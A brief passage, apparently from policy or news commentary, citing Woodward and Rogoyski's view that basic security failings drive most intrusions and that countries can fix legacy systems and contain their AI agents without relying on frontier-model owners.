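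Woodward and Rogoyski caution that basic security failings still explain most successful intrusions, so losing access to a frontier model is more of a future danger than an immediate one. A country can repair old systems and contain the agents it uses without permission from whoever owns the best AI. Doing so would also reduce the harm if it lost access during an attack.
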